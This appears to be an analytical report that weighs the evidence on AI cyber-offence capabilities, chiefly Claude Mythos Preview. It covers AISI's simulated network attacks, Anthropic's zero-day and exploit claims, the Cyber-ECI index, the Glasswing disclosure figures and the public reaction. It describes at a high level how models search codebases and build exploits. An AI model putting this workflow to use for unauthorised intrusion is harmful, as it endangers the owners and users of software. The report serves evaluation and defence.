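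Experiments with opponents are rarer, and those from 2025 used models that are now well out of date. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports success rates of about 70 per cent on tests of security knowledge, but only 20 to 40 per cent in multi-step attack-and-defence contests. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so opposition may explain only part of the drop. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compared agents as attackers and defenders and found that the defenders' effectiveness depended heavily on what counted as success. For example, a defender might keep an intruder out by shutting down a service that customers need. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders.

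AISI has tried models on one real, defended system, its own cloud platform. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to search a test copy of the platform for configuration mistakes. They found some, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Models can therefore help find real weaknesses in a defended environment, but the staff were working on their own system and did not need to avoid detection.

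Haigh warned that Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks by themselves, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. This is an informed judgment about weaker networks, which AISI's test did not measure directly.

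Safeguards on the leading models would not prevent such attacks indefinitely. AISI also assesses open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer's supervision. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart tested how well one of these, Kimi K3, could turn known flaws into exploits, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security quotes Haigh as saying that AISI's work suggests open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones. He therefore expects open-weight models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's during 2027.

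In April 2026, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents. The next version of Zero Energy will have better network isolation and two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. Starting outside will test the stage that the Astra models were able to skip because of the router fault.

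## Claude Mythos Preview: the claims and the checks

In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview took over simulated networks that no earlier model had taken over. Its developer, Anthropic, had made broader claims about real software when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and offered it first to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Outside evidence supports Anthropic's claims about exploit development much better than its claims about vulnerability discovery.

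### What Anthropic claimed

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, claimed that the model could find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had already found thousands of severe ones. The paper said the model could also turn such flaws into working exploits, often with no human help after the first request. It reported that Anthropic engineers without formal security training had asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit by the next morning.

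The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and told Mythos Preview, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then started on the most promising files, reading the code and running the program to check suspected flaws. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important enough to keep.

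The oldest flaw they described had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It lets an outsider crash the machine. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

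Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider full control of a file server. The target was unusually easy because the protections that normally stop such an attack did not cover that part of the code. An independent company had already used Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, though with human guidance.

Carlini and colleagues also reported failures. Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. Its successful Linux exploits only helped someone who already had an account on the machine. Nearly a dozen of these combined two to four flaws. In browsers, it built the core of an attack by itself, but the researchers worked with it to make the attack more serious, in one case extending it to the whole operating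 system. The claim about "every major web browser" therefore doesn't mean that the model took over a computer through each of them unaided.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from its unpublished reports and exploits. When it releases a document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the document existed in April. This stops Anthropic from inventing evidence later. As Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, though, a fingerprint doesn't show whether the document is any good.

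### Thousands of severe flaws

When Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws, people had reviewed only 198 of the reports. The reviewers, security contractors hired by Anthropic, agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases and came within one level in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the remaining findings were similar, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

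Anthropic sent the flaws that looked most severe to reviewers first, so the 198 were not a random sample. If they had been, the true rate of exact agreement would probably be between 84 and 93 per cent, which is precise enough. The calculation also assumes that each report describes a different flaw, that the software's maintainers would rate it as the contractors did, and that the model is equally reliable on all kinds of flaw. Standard tools can confirm a memory error automatically, but they can't confirm that a login page lets in the wrong people.

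A much larger check followed within weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real and that 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were high or critical. If the second percentage held for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 would be high or critical.

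The April and May percentages measure different things. A flaw moved from critical to high counts as a disagreement in the April figure but still counts as severe in the May figure, which should have made the May figure higher. If the April reviewers mostly saw flaws that the model had rated high or critical, as Anthropic's procedure suggests, the May figure should have been at least about 89 per cent, not 62 per cent. The April sample was probably too favourable to support the extrapolation.

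Maintainers have been even more sceptical of Claude's severity ratings. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but his figures come from Anthropic's own public ledger. The findings with both ratings may not be typical of the rest.

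Some reports also duplicate others. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries as duplicates, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). If the estimate of 3,900 contained the same share of duplicates, about 3,000 distinct flaws would remain. This correction is rough because the ledger and the estimate cover different sets of findings.

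The claim of "thousands" therefore still holds after these checks, although the number is probably about half what the model's own ratings implied. Some of the flaws are serious. One, in the encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors. But most of the total is still an estimate, and the checks don't show how many of these flaws another model would have found.

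### Exploits with some protections missing

Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the April post, Carlini and colleagues report repeating the test with Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

These are counts of successful attempts, so the 181 exploits may involve only a few different flaws. Carlini and colleagues also gave no exact number of attempts for either model, so readers cannot calculate success rates. In Anthropic's later study of 18 published Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview exploited eight and Opus 4.6 exploited one, which is still a large difference but far smaller than 181 to two.

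According to a footnote, the test used a stand-in for the part of Firefox that handles web pages, without the browser's process sandbox or its other outer defences. The sandbox confines a page's code, so an attacker who took over that part of Firefox would need at least one more exploit to reach the rest of the computer. The 181 exploits would therefore not have been enough on their own to take over a Firefox user's computer. The post's statement that all the exploits it discusses worked on fully protected systems is not true of these. The comparison between the two models is still informative because the same protections were missing for both.

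Another of Anthropic's tests used about a thousand open-source projects that Google's free fuzzing service already covers. Each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input), and the researchers graded the worst crash it caused on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at level 1, about 100 at level 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the first two levels, more than twice as many as either earlier model, and a handful at levels 3 and 4. The bigger change was in how much it could do with a flaw. On ten fully patched targets it reached level 5, complete control over what the program does next.

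### Epoch AI's cyber index

All of these results came from Anthropic, which built the model. In June, Epoch AI looked for other evidence by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, and many come from outside Anthropic.

Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. The Cyber-ECI is a modified version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, which gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score is

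*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce the known scores. This puts a model that has taken only hard tests on the same scale as one that has taken only easy tests, if enough other models have taken both kinds.

Three of the benchmarks were important in the debate about Mythos Preview. Each gives the model a description of a real, known flaw.

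| Benchmark | Flaws | What counts as success | Security protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws | Crashing the flawed version of a program but not the patched one | Not relevant to causing a crash |
| ExploitBench | 41 in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome | Up to 16 steps, ending with running the attacker's own code inside the browser's sandbox | On |
| ExploitGym | 898 in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs | Running the attacker's own code, proved by reading a secret | Off |

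Some tasks in these sets are impossible, so Epoch AI adjusted the scores. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 60 to 70 per cent of its flaws could be exploited, and Epoch AI treated 65 per cent, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score. It found that any ceiling of 50 per cent or more gave similar results.

Since early 2025, the best scores on the index had risen roughly in a straight line. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of this line, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The old trend would have reached the same level around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The two intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain.

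Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 cryptocurrency programs that attackers had exploited. Anthropic created SCONE-Bench and supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so only the AISI ranges are fully independent of the company. The index also mixes scores from single attempts with scores that credit the best of 8 or 16 attempts, and it includes a security company's private test whose details Epoch AI could not confirm. These weaknesses cast more doubt on the exact size of the lead in months than on its existence, which AISI's tests and Anthropic's study of published flaws also support.

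### Why GPT-5.5 looked just as good

Some critics had dismissed Anthropic's claims because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests. Their figures were often accurate, but the comparison was misleading, partly because two versions of Mythos Preview were in use. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before Anthropic had finished training it, while the Glasswing partners received a much stronger version in April. Epoch AI found that the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5. The difference between the versions became clearer when AISI later tested the newer one, which completed an industrial range that neither the early checkpoint nor GPT-5.5 had completed.

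Many of the tests were also too easy. Suppose the slope in the formula above is 1 and two models have abilities of 4 and 5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, they score 98.2 and 99.3 per cent, a gap that a few badly written tasks could hide. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 4.5, they score 38 and 62 per cent.

CyberGym measures whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities. The News International's *Project Glasswing explained* reported Anthropic's launch figures for a test that fits this description, with Mythos Preview at 83.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 at 66.6 per cent. Epoch AI later used an updated CyberGym score of 74 per cent for Opus 4.6. It assumed that about 5 per cent of the tasks were impossible because their descriptions were too vague, which would limit scores to about 95 per cent, and it suspected that the real limit was lower. The instructions don't make clear that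 a model has to use the flaw described, so a model can cause a crash through a different flaw and get no credit. Anthropic found that leading models caused some crash at least 95 per cent of the time.

The critics wrongly assumed that equal scores on these tests meant equal ability. Anthropic's supporters could also make a mistake by treating the April ranking as permanent. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced in June, completed 36.7 per cent of runs on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a test of whole attacks. Mythos Preview completed 29.2 per cent and Opus 4.8 completed 16.6 per cent.

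### More flaws found and more money spent

Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models, so it looked instead at CVE records from 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview on their software. The number of high- and critical-severity entries was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

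The number of flaws found depends on how good the tool is and how much people search with it, and both changed at once. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, which would pay for about five million runs at the OpenBSD search's cost of roughly $20 each. OpenAI was also funding a similar programme, Daybreak. If the organisations searched three or four times as much, they might have found as many extra flaws with an older model, although each additional search usually finds less than the one before.

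Some of April's entries may also describe flaws that organisations had found earlier with other tools, because they usually publish a flaw some time after finding it. Comparing these organisations with similar companies that had no access to Mythos Preview would help to separate the model's contribution from a general increase in searching for flaws.

The partners' own accounts are favourable but don't solve the problem. Anthropic reported in May that the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure behind popular websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-positive rate better than human testers'. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that AI had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into its own products) in less than three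 weeks, but it credited several models, including OpenAI's.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* rejects the claim that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws as "just not true", and complains that Anthropic releases too little detail. The complaint is fair, but if the published evidence is too thin to show that Mythos Preview is better, it is also too thin to support a flat denial.

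### Firefox and curl

Mythos Preview gave very different results on Firefox and curl. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic. In curl, Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, and the maintainers confirmed one, of low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, while Garrity counts three as false positives and one as a bug with no effect on security.

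Some of the difference comes from the programs themselves. Firefox is far larger than curl and has to run code from any website a user visits, so it has more places where flaws could go unnoticed. curl's maintainers had also spent months fixing what other AI tools had found. Firefox had already been searched with Opus 4.6, but probably less thoroughly for its size.

Effort may explain the rest, since Mozilla's engineers could work with the model over time on code they knew well, whereas the curl result comes from one scan. Nobody can say how much of the tenfold increase came from the better model without knowing how many runs each search involved, or how much Mozilla had spent on the earlier one with Opus 4.6. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but said the model had found no new kinds of vulnerability.

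Stenberg saw "no evidence" that the scan had found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI went further and said the earlier tools seemed to have found everything in curl that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. That is hard to believe, because curl published 51 more vulnerabilities between early May and mid-October, and at least some of those flaws were probably in the code when the scan took place. One was the high-severity flaw that Anthropic reported in September. The low count in May may therefore have reflected the limits of one scan as much as the state of curl's code.

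### What small models can recognise

AISLE, the security start-up whose researcher Stanislav Fort had earlier reported bugs to curl, claims that older or smaller models can find at least some of the same flaws as Mythos Preview. If that is right, Mythos Preview is less important for discovery than Anthropic suggested. According to Epoch AI, AISLE found that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do.

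The obvious objection is that recognising a flaw in an already selected passage is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase, because whoever selects the passage has done most of the search. In Heelan's experiment, o3 found a known Linux flaw much less often when he gave it more code to read.

False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose that a small model flags 90 per cent of flawed functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) and 5 per cent of sound ones. It would score 90 per cent on a test that uses only flawed functions. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, it would flag 9 flawed functions and about 500 sound ones. Checking them all at two hours each would take over 1,000 hours. A model that flagged every function would get a perfect score on the test, but it would not help anyone find the flaws in the program.

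The objection has limits, because Anthropic also narrowed the search by giving each copy of Mythos Preview one file to concentrate on. A defender could do the same with thousands of copies of a cheap model. Whether that would work depends mainly on filtering the results, which may be where a more capable model has its real advantage. A model that can write exploits can use them to test suspected flaws, and a flaw it has exploited is unlikely to be a false alarm.

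Epoch AI similarly judged that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay mostly in producing fewer false positives and rating severity better. The claim about false positives fits Cloudflare's experience and the 90.6 per cent of findings that reviewers confirmed, but maintainers' later ratings cast doubt on the claim about severity. Mythos Preview may still rate severity better than earlier models did, but its ratings are much too high by the maintainers' standards.

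### A fair test of discovery

To settle the question, testers would have to give several models the same budget and the same code. The budget should be an amount of money, because one run of an expensive model may cost as much as many runs of a cheap one. It should also cover the cost of having people check the reports, because otherwise a model that produces thousands of false alarms would seem cheap. Since newer models tend to gain more from large budgets, the testers should repeat the comparison with several budgets.

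The test should use software that nobody has searched with AI before. Earlier tools have removed the easy flaws from programs such as curl, which makes every model look weak, and a model may have memorized flaws that are already public. Experts would then judge each report without knowing which model produced it, count the distinct flaws, rate their severity and record the hours spent on checking.

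Nobody would know how many flaws the code contained, but the overlap between the models' findings would give a rough estimate. If one model found 60 flaws and another found 50, with 30 in common, the estimated total would be 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. This assumes that the models search independently. In practice both would probably find the easiest flaws, so the true total would be higher.

A cheaper version could use Mozilla's results. Researchers could give Firefox as it was before the 271 fixes to older models whose training ended before the fixes became public, and count how many of the flaws they found on the same budget. If Opus 4.6 found 200, more spending would explain most of the increase in Mozilla's count, but if it found 30, Mythos Preview would be the main reason.

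Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points already has some of these features. Each model had one run at each entry point, and Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for each of the older models. Epoch AI thinks a later version of this test may be the closest thing to a discovery benchmark, although it also measures exploitation. But giving each model the same number of runs does not give each the same budget, and the older models might have narrowed the gap with extra runs. The projects had also been through years of fuzzing. The results suggest that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws, though by less than the surge in CVE records might imply.

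### Project Glasswing since May

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including suppliers of energy, water and health care, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. Anthropic has published no full list of the partners' findings, but it tracks its own scans of open-source software on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

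| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6 to 12 per cent, leaving nearly 4,500 without one. In May, Anthropic said that several maintainers had too little time for the reports and that some had asked it to slow down. It also said that a severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that had been patched, 75 of 530 at the time, so the typical wait must be much longer.

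VulnCheck gives a bleaker account, reporting only 217 fixes from almost 38,000 findings, with just 15 added between September and November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats these numbers, which count only the ledger entries that Anthropic has marked as fixed. The dashboard's total of patched flaws, which Garrity himself had given as 421 in September, rose by 208 by November. Anthropic has not fully explained why its two counts differ so much, and Garrity was right to point out the mismatch, but the slower-growing count is poor evidence that patching has stopped.

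Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates therefore show that Anthropic had counted some flaws more than once, a mistake it admitted when it lowered several totals in November. VulnCheck instead took the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Garrity's finding that maintainers had patched 18 published flaws before Anthropic reported them is better evidence for his concern about delays.

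His doubts about the "true positive rate", which Anthropic now puts at 94.2 per cent, are better founded. The rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms have reviewed. It counts a real flaw as a success even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Maintainers received 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent 3,225 of these without an outside firm's review, and warns that they may include false positives.

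Anthropic is now moving more of the checking to maintainers who agree to do it. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reported on 8 October that the company's staff and contractors had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The service, OSS Scanner, sends its findings directly to projects that sign up. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a check of 97 findings that OSS Scanner had rated high or critical, in which 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but already known, and one was wrong.

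curl's experience with the service was much worse, since its maintainers confirmed only five of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and one as medium, according to Stenberg, so the two results don't conflict. Serious flaws often have effects that are easy to demonstrate, while the line between a minor vulnerability and an ordinary bug depends on each project's rules. Stenberg also doesn't think that Anthropic has said which model the scanner uses, which makes it hard to treat either result as a test of Mythos Preview.

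Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, partly to pay for patching. Anthropic had already donated $4 million in cash to open-source security groups under Project Glasswing. Because the credits pay for use of Anthropic's models rather than maintainers' time, they will reduce the backlog only if the models can do much of the checking and repair. At curl, most fixes still needed human work in November.

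## How the public, officials and commentators received Mythos

The first large outside check of Mythos Preview's findings appeared in late May 2026. Investors, officials and newspapers reacted much sooner, in some cases before Anthropic had announced the model. Most early reactions therefore relied on Anthropic's own account, and people drew opposite conclusions from it.

### Shares, banks and headlines

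In late March, a draft blog post leaked from Anthropic's website system, describing the coming model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Shares in several security companies fell on 27 March. According to StockStory's *CrowdStrike, Zscaler, and SentinelOne Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026), investors feared that AI would detect threats so well that customers would buy fewer security products. The same day, Kumaresan's *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (2026) reported that analysts at the investment bank Stephens thought such models might instead increase threats.

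| Date in 2026 | Reaction | Claim it relied on | Published checks by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Security shares fall | Leaked draft | None |
| 7 April | US officials warn bank chiefs | Anthropic's internal tests, and the prospect of similar models | Review of 198 findings by Anthropic's contractors |
| Week of 7 April | Alarmed newspaper columns | Anthropic's announcement | The same review |
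| Days after 7 April | UK financial authorities discuss the risk | Anthropic's announcement | The same review, while AISI had early access to the model |
| April and May | Security shares rise | Expected demand for protection | AISI's tests and, from 22 May, the larger review |

Share prices are weak evidence of whether Anthropic was right. CrowdStrike fell 7 per cent on 9 April, but by 21 May the cybersecurity sector was having its best rally on record, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026). *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector* reports that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks each rose more than 70 per cent between April and the end of May. Investors believed both times that the model was powerful, but changed their minds about who would profit from it. Security shares had also fallen earlier in the year because of other AI tools,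 so the effect of Mythos is hard to isolate.

In the best-known official reaction, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury on the day Mythos was announced. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the aim was to make banks aware of possible future risks from Mythos and similar models. OODA Loop lists the heads of five banks as present and says that JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television but made it sound less urgent, explaining that the bankers were in Washington anyway.

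The officials may have known more than the public. Anthropic had been discussing the model with the US government, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the meeting undoubtedly reflected those talks. But Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* attributes Anthropic's decision to withhold the model to the company's internal testing, so the officials' information probably came from Anthropic too. They didn't need proof to justify a warning, because asking banks to check their defences does little harm if the claims are exaggerated, and waiting for independent tests would have delayed the warning. The meeting therefore shows that officials took the claims seriously, but it doesn't show that they had confirmed them.

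In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the NCSC began urgent discussions within days, according to *That Mythos Moment*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The firm writes that AISI's evaluation then "debunked extreme fears", but this overstates the evidence because AISI's simulated networks had no defenders.

Some press coverage went well beyond what Anthropic had claimed. The company said it had found thousands of severe flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser". In a New York Times column that week, quoted in Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Thomas Friedman warned that if the tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country would be able to "hack any major infrastructure system". He did not consider whether anyone could exploit the flaws or get past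 a network's other defences.

### The 80,000 Hours explainer

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and encourages people to work on risks from AI, released an explainer video a few days after the announcement. Its presenter, Rob Wiblin, called Mythos "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew that line. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, set out the reasoning behind it:

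- Mythos seemed able to find serious zero-days in every major browser and operating system Anthropic had tried.
- That resembled the ability of the best state hacking groups, and Mythos could also help with deceptive emails and other routine work.
- Those groups can break into any normal person's or company's computers if they try hard enough.
- Mythos could therefore probably do the same, given enough computing and some help from Anthropic.

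The comparison with state hackers is the weak point, because those hackers can both find flaws and combine them into a complete attack. Wiblin acknowledged that Anthropic had not shown that Mythos could build such an attack against fully updated Windows, Mac and Linux machines. He added that only the best state-level attackers had ever broken into iPhones remotely. Anthropic's post had already reported failed attempts to exploit the Linux kernel remotely.

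Wiblin was "50/50" on whether people had overstated Mythos's abilities. One of his arguments that they had not was that Firefox's security fixes had risen from 25 in January to 423 in April. He attributed the rise both to Mythos and to the software that Mozilla had built around the models. Other causes seem to have mattered too, since by his figures April's total would still have been 152 without the 271 flaws that Mozilla found while testing Mythos, more than twice the roughly 65 a month in February and March.

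Wiblin also argued that Mythos's lead over other models was irrelevant to how society should respond. If GPT-5.5 was just as good, he reasoned, that was more worrying, because dangerous abilities were spreading faster. This is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't support the claim that Mythos was exceptional. It also makes the alarm hard to refute, since both a large lead and no lead become reasons to worry. Wiblin did name one possible test, which was whether Anthropic could eventually produce the unreleased findings whose fingerprints it had published. If it couldn't, its credibility would suffer.

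Wiblin still thought his video had been right to call for a major response. A reader who works in detecting and responding to attacks wrote that models can cause serious harm without being able to break into every system, because automating part of an attack already leaves overworked defenders less time to react.

### The case for dismissal

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, replied to Friedman the following week. He argued that Mythos had no new ability, since GPT-4 had exploited published flaws in 2024 and Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days. He considered Mythos's 16-point lead over Opus 4.6 on a security benchmark solid but incremental progress. He also cited reports that small, cheap models could find some of the same flaws.

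Newport was right that readers had mistaken a continuing trend for a sudden event, and right about the protections missing from the Firefox test. But the failure rate on the benchmark fell by half, from 33.4 to 16.9 per cent. He also said little about exploit development, where the difference between the two Anthropic models was much larger.

Newport's evidence from small models was weaker than it looked. He presented statements by the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by Stanislav Fort as separate findings. A reader pointed out that both came from the same experiment by Fort's company, AISLE, which had given the models the flawed function directly, often with hints. AISLE called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve if they searched entirely on their own. Newport also attributed the 2024 GPT-4 study to IBM, but researchers at the University of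 Illinois carried it out.

He concluded that readers should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent had checked them. That rule is reasonable, but his further suggestion that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks also needs evidence. AISI's test results were evidence against it, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that Opus 4.6 never finished.

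Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made the same argument more briefly. According to Stephenson Harwood, he dismissed the reaction as "drama" and said smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Other critics recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had called its GPT-2 model too dangerous for general release. The comparison is a good reason to distrust such announcements, but it isn't evidence about Mythos's abilities.

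### Accepting the ability but doubting its importance

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie took Anthropic's examples seriously but wanted to know how typical they were. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security on 17 April, they complained that the public had seen the successes but not the false alarms. Other researchers had found that models that catch nearly every real bug also report convincing flaws in correct code. The review Anthropic published in May partly answers the objection, but it covered only findings the model had rated high or critical, while Schneier and Lie had asked about its unfiltered output.

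Even this careful essay overstated some of Anthropic's claims. It called the 181 Firefox exploits "usable attacks", although they could not get past the browser's outer defences.

Schneier and Lie also expected Mythos to do best on software resembling the code it had learned from, such as browsers and popular open-source programs. They thought it would probably do worse on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' systems. They argued that an attacker who knew one of those fields well could make up for the model's weakness, but that the roughly 50 organisations with early access could not supply enough specialists to defend all of those fields. A reader doubted that this mattered, since software in those fields is often so insecure that attackers could find its flaws without Mythos.

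In April, Schneier and Lie thought it "unclear" how much of an advance Mythos was. In a later post about Project Glasswing, Schneier flatly rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Wiblin, by contrast, had become less certain over time.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, had a different objection. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," he said in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said companies already had many known flaws that they did not fix, so finding more would change nothing. And intruders could still trick employees into giving them access.

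Lindner pointed out that more than 99 per cent of Mythos's findings were unpatched. In April this was weak evidence, because maintainers had not yet heard about most of the flaws. It looks stronger now, since most of the flaws reported to maintainers were still unpatched in November. Mythos could still matter, because a model that turns neglected flaws into working exploits makes those flaws more dangerous, even if it never finds a new one.

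Zach Lewis, who runs information security at a health sciences university in St. Louis, told the same reporter that he feared Mythos would let people with little coding experience attack systems. He advised patching known flaws and strictly limiting what each employee's account can do, but this advice would also suit someone with Lindner's view.

### What each side had to gain

Anthropic benefits if customers and governments believe that its models are uniquely powerful. The investor Marc Andreessen suggested another motive for withholding Mythos, a lack of computing capacity for a general release. This was plausible because Anthropic's services had been suffering frequent outages, and both motives could be real. However, Anthropic also loses sales by withholding a model, and publishing fingerprints of unreleased findings would be risky if it were bluffing.

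Security companies had interests on both sides of the argument. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were Glasswing partners, and a frightening model could increase demand for their products. AISLE sells its own AI system for finding flaws, so it benefits if customers believe they don't need Mythos. Lindner's employer sells software that protects applications, which fits his view that finding flaws is not the main problem.

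Commentators have interests too. 80,000 Hours wants people to take AI risks seriously, and Newport has built part of his audience by questioning AI hype. Officials risk far more blame for ignoring a real danger than for warning about an exaggerated one. These interests don't show who was right, but they suggest which missing facts to look for. Anthropic's April post left out the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, and AISLE's headline result left out how often small models raise false alarms on sound code. Either figure would have made the company's product or argument look less impressive.

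### Surveys of the public and of professionals

People were worried about AI and security before Mythos. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) covered a Gallup poll on attacks by foreign governments, and Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026) reported results from February. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by an advocacy group, followed the announcement, as did an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

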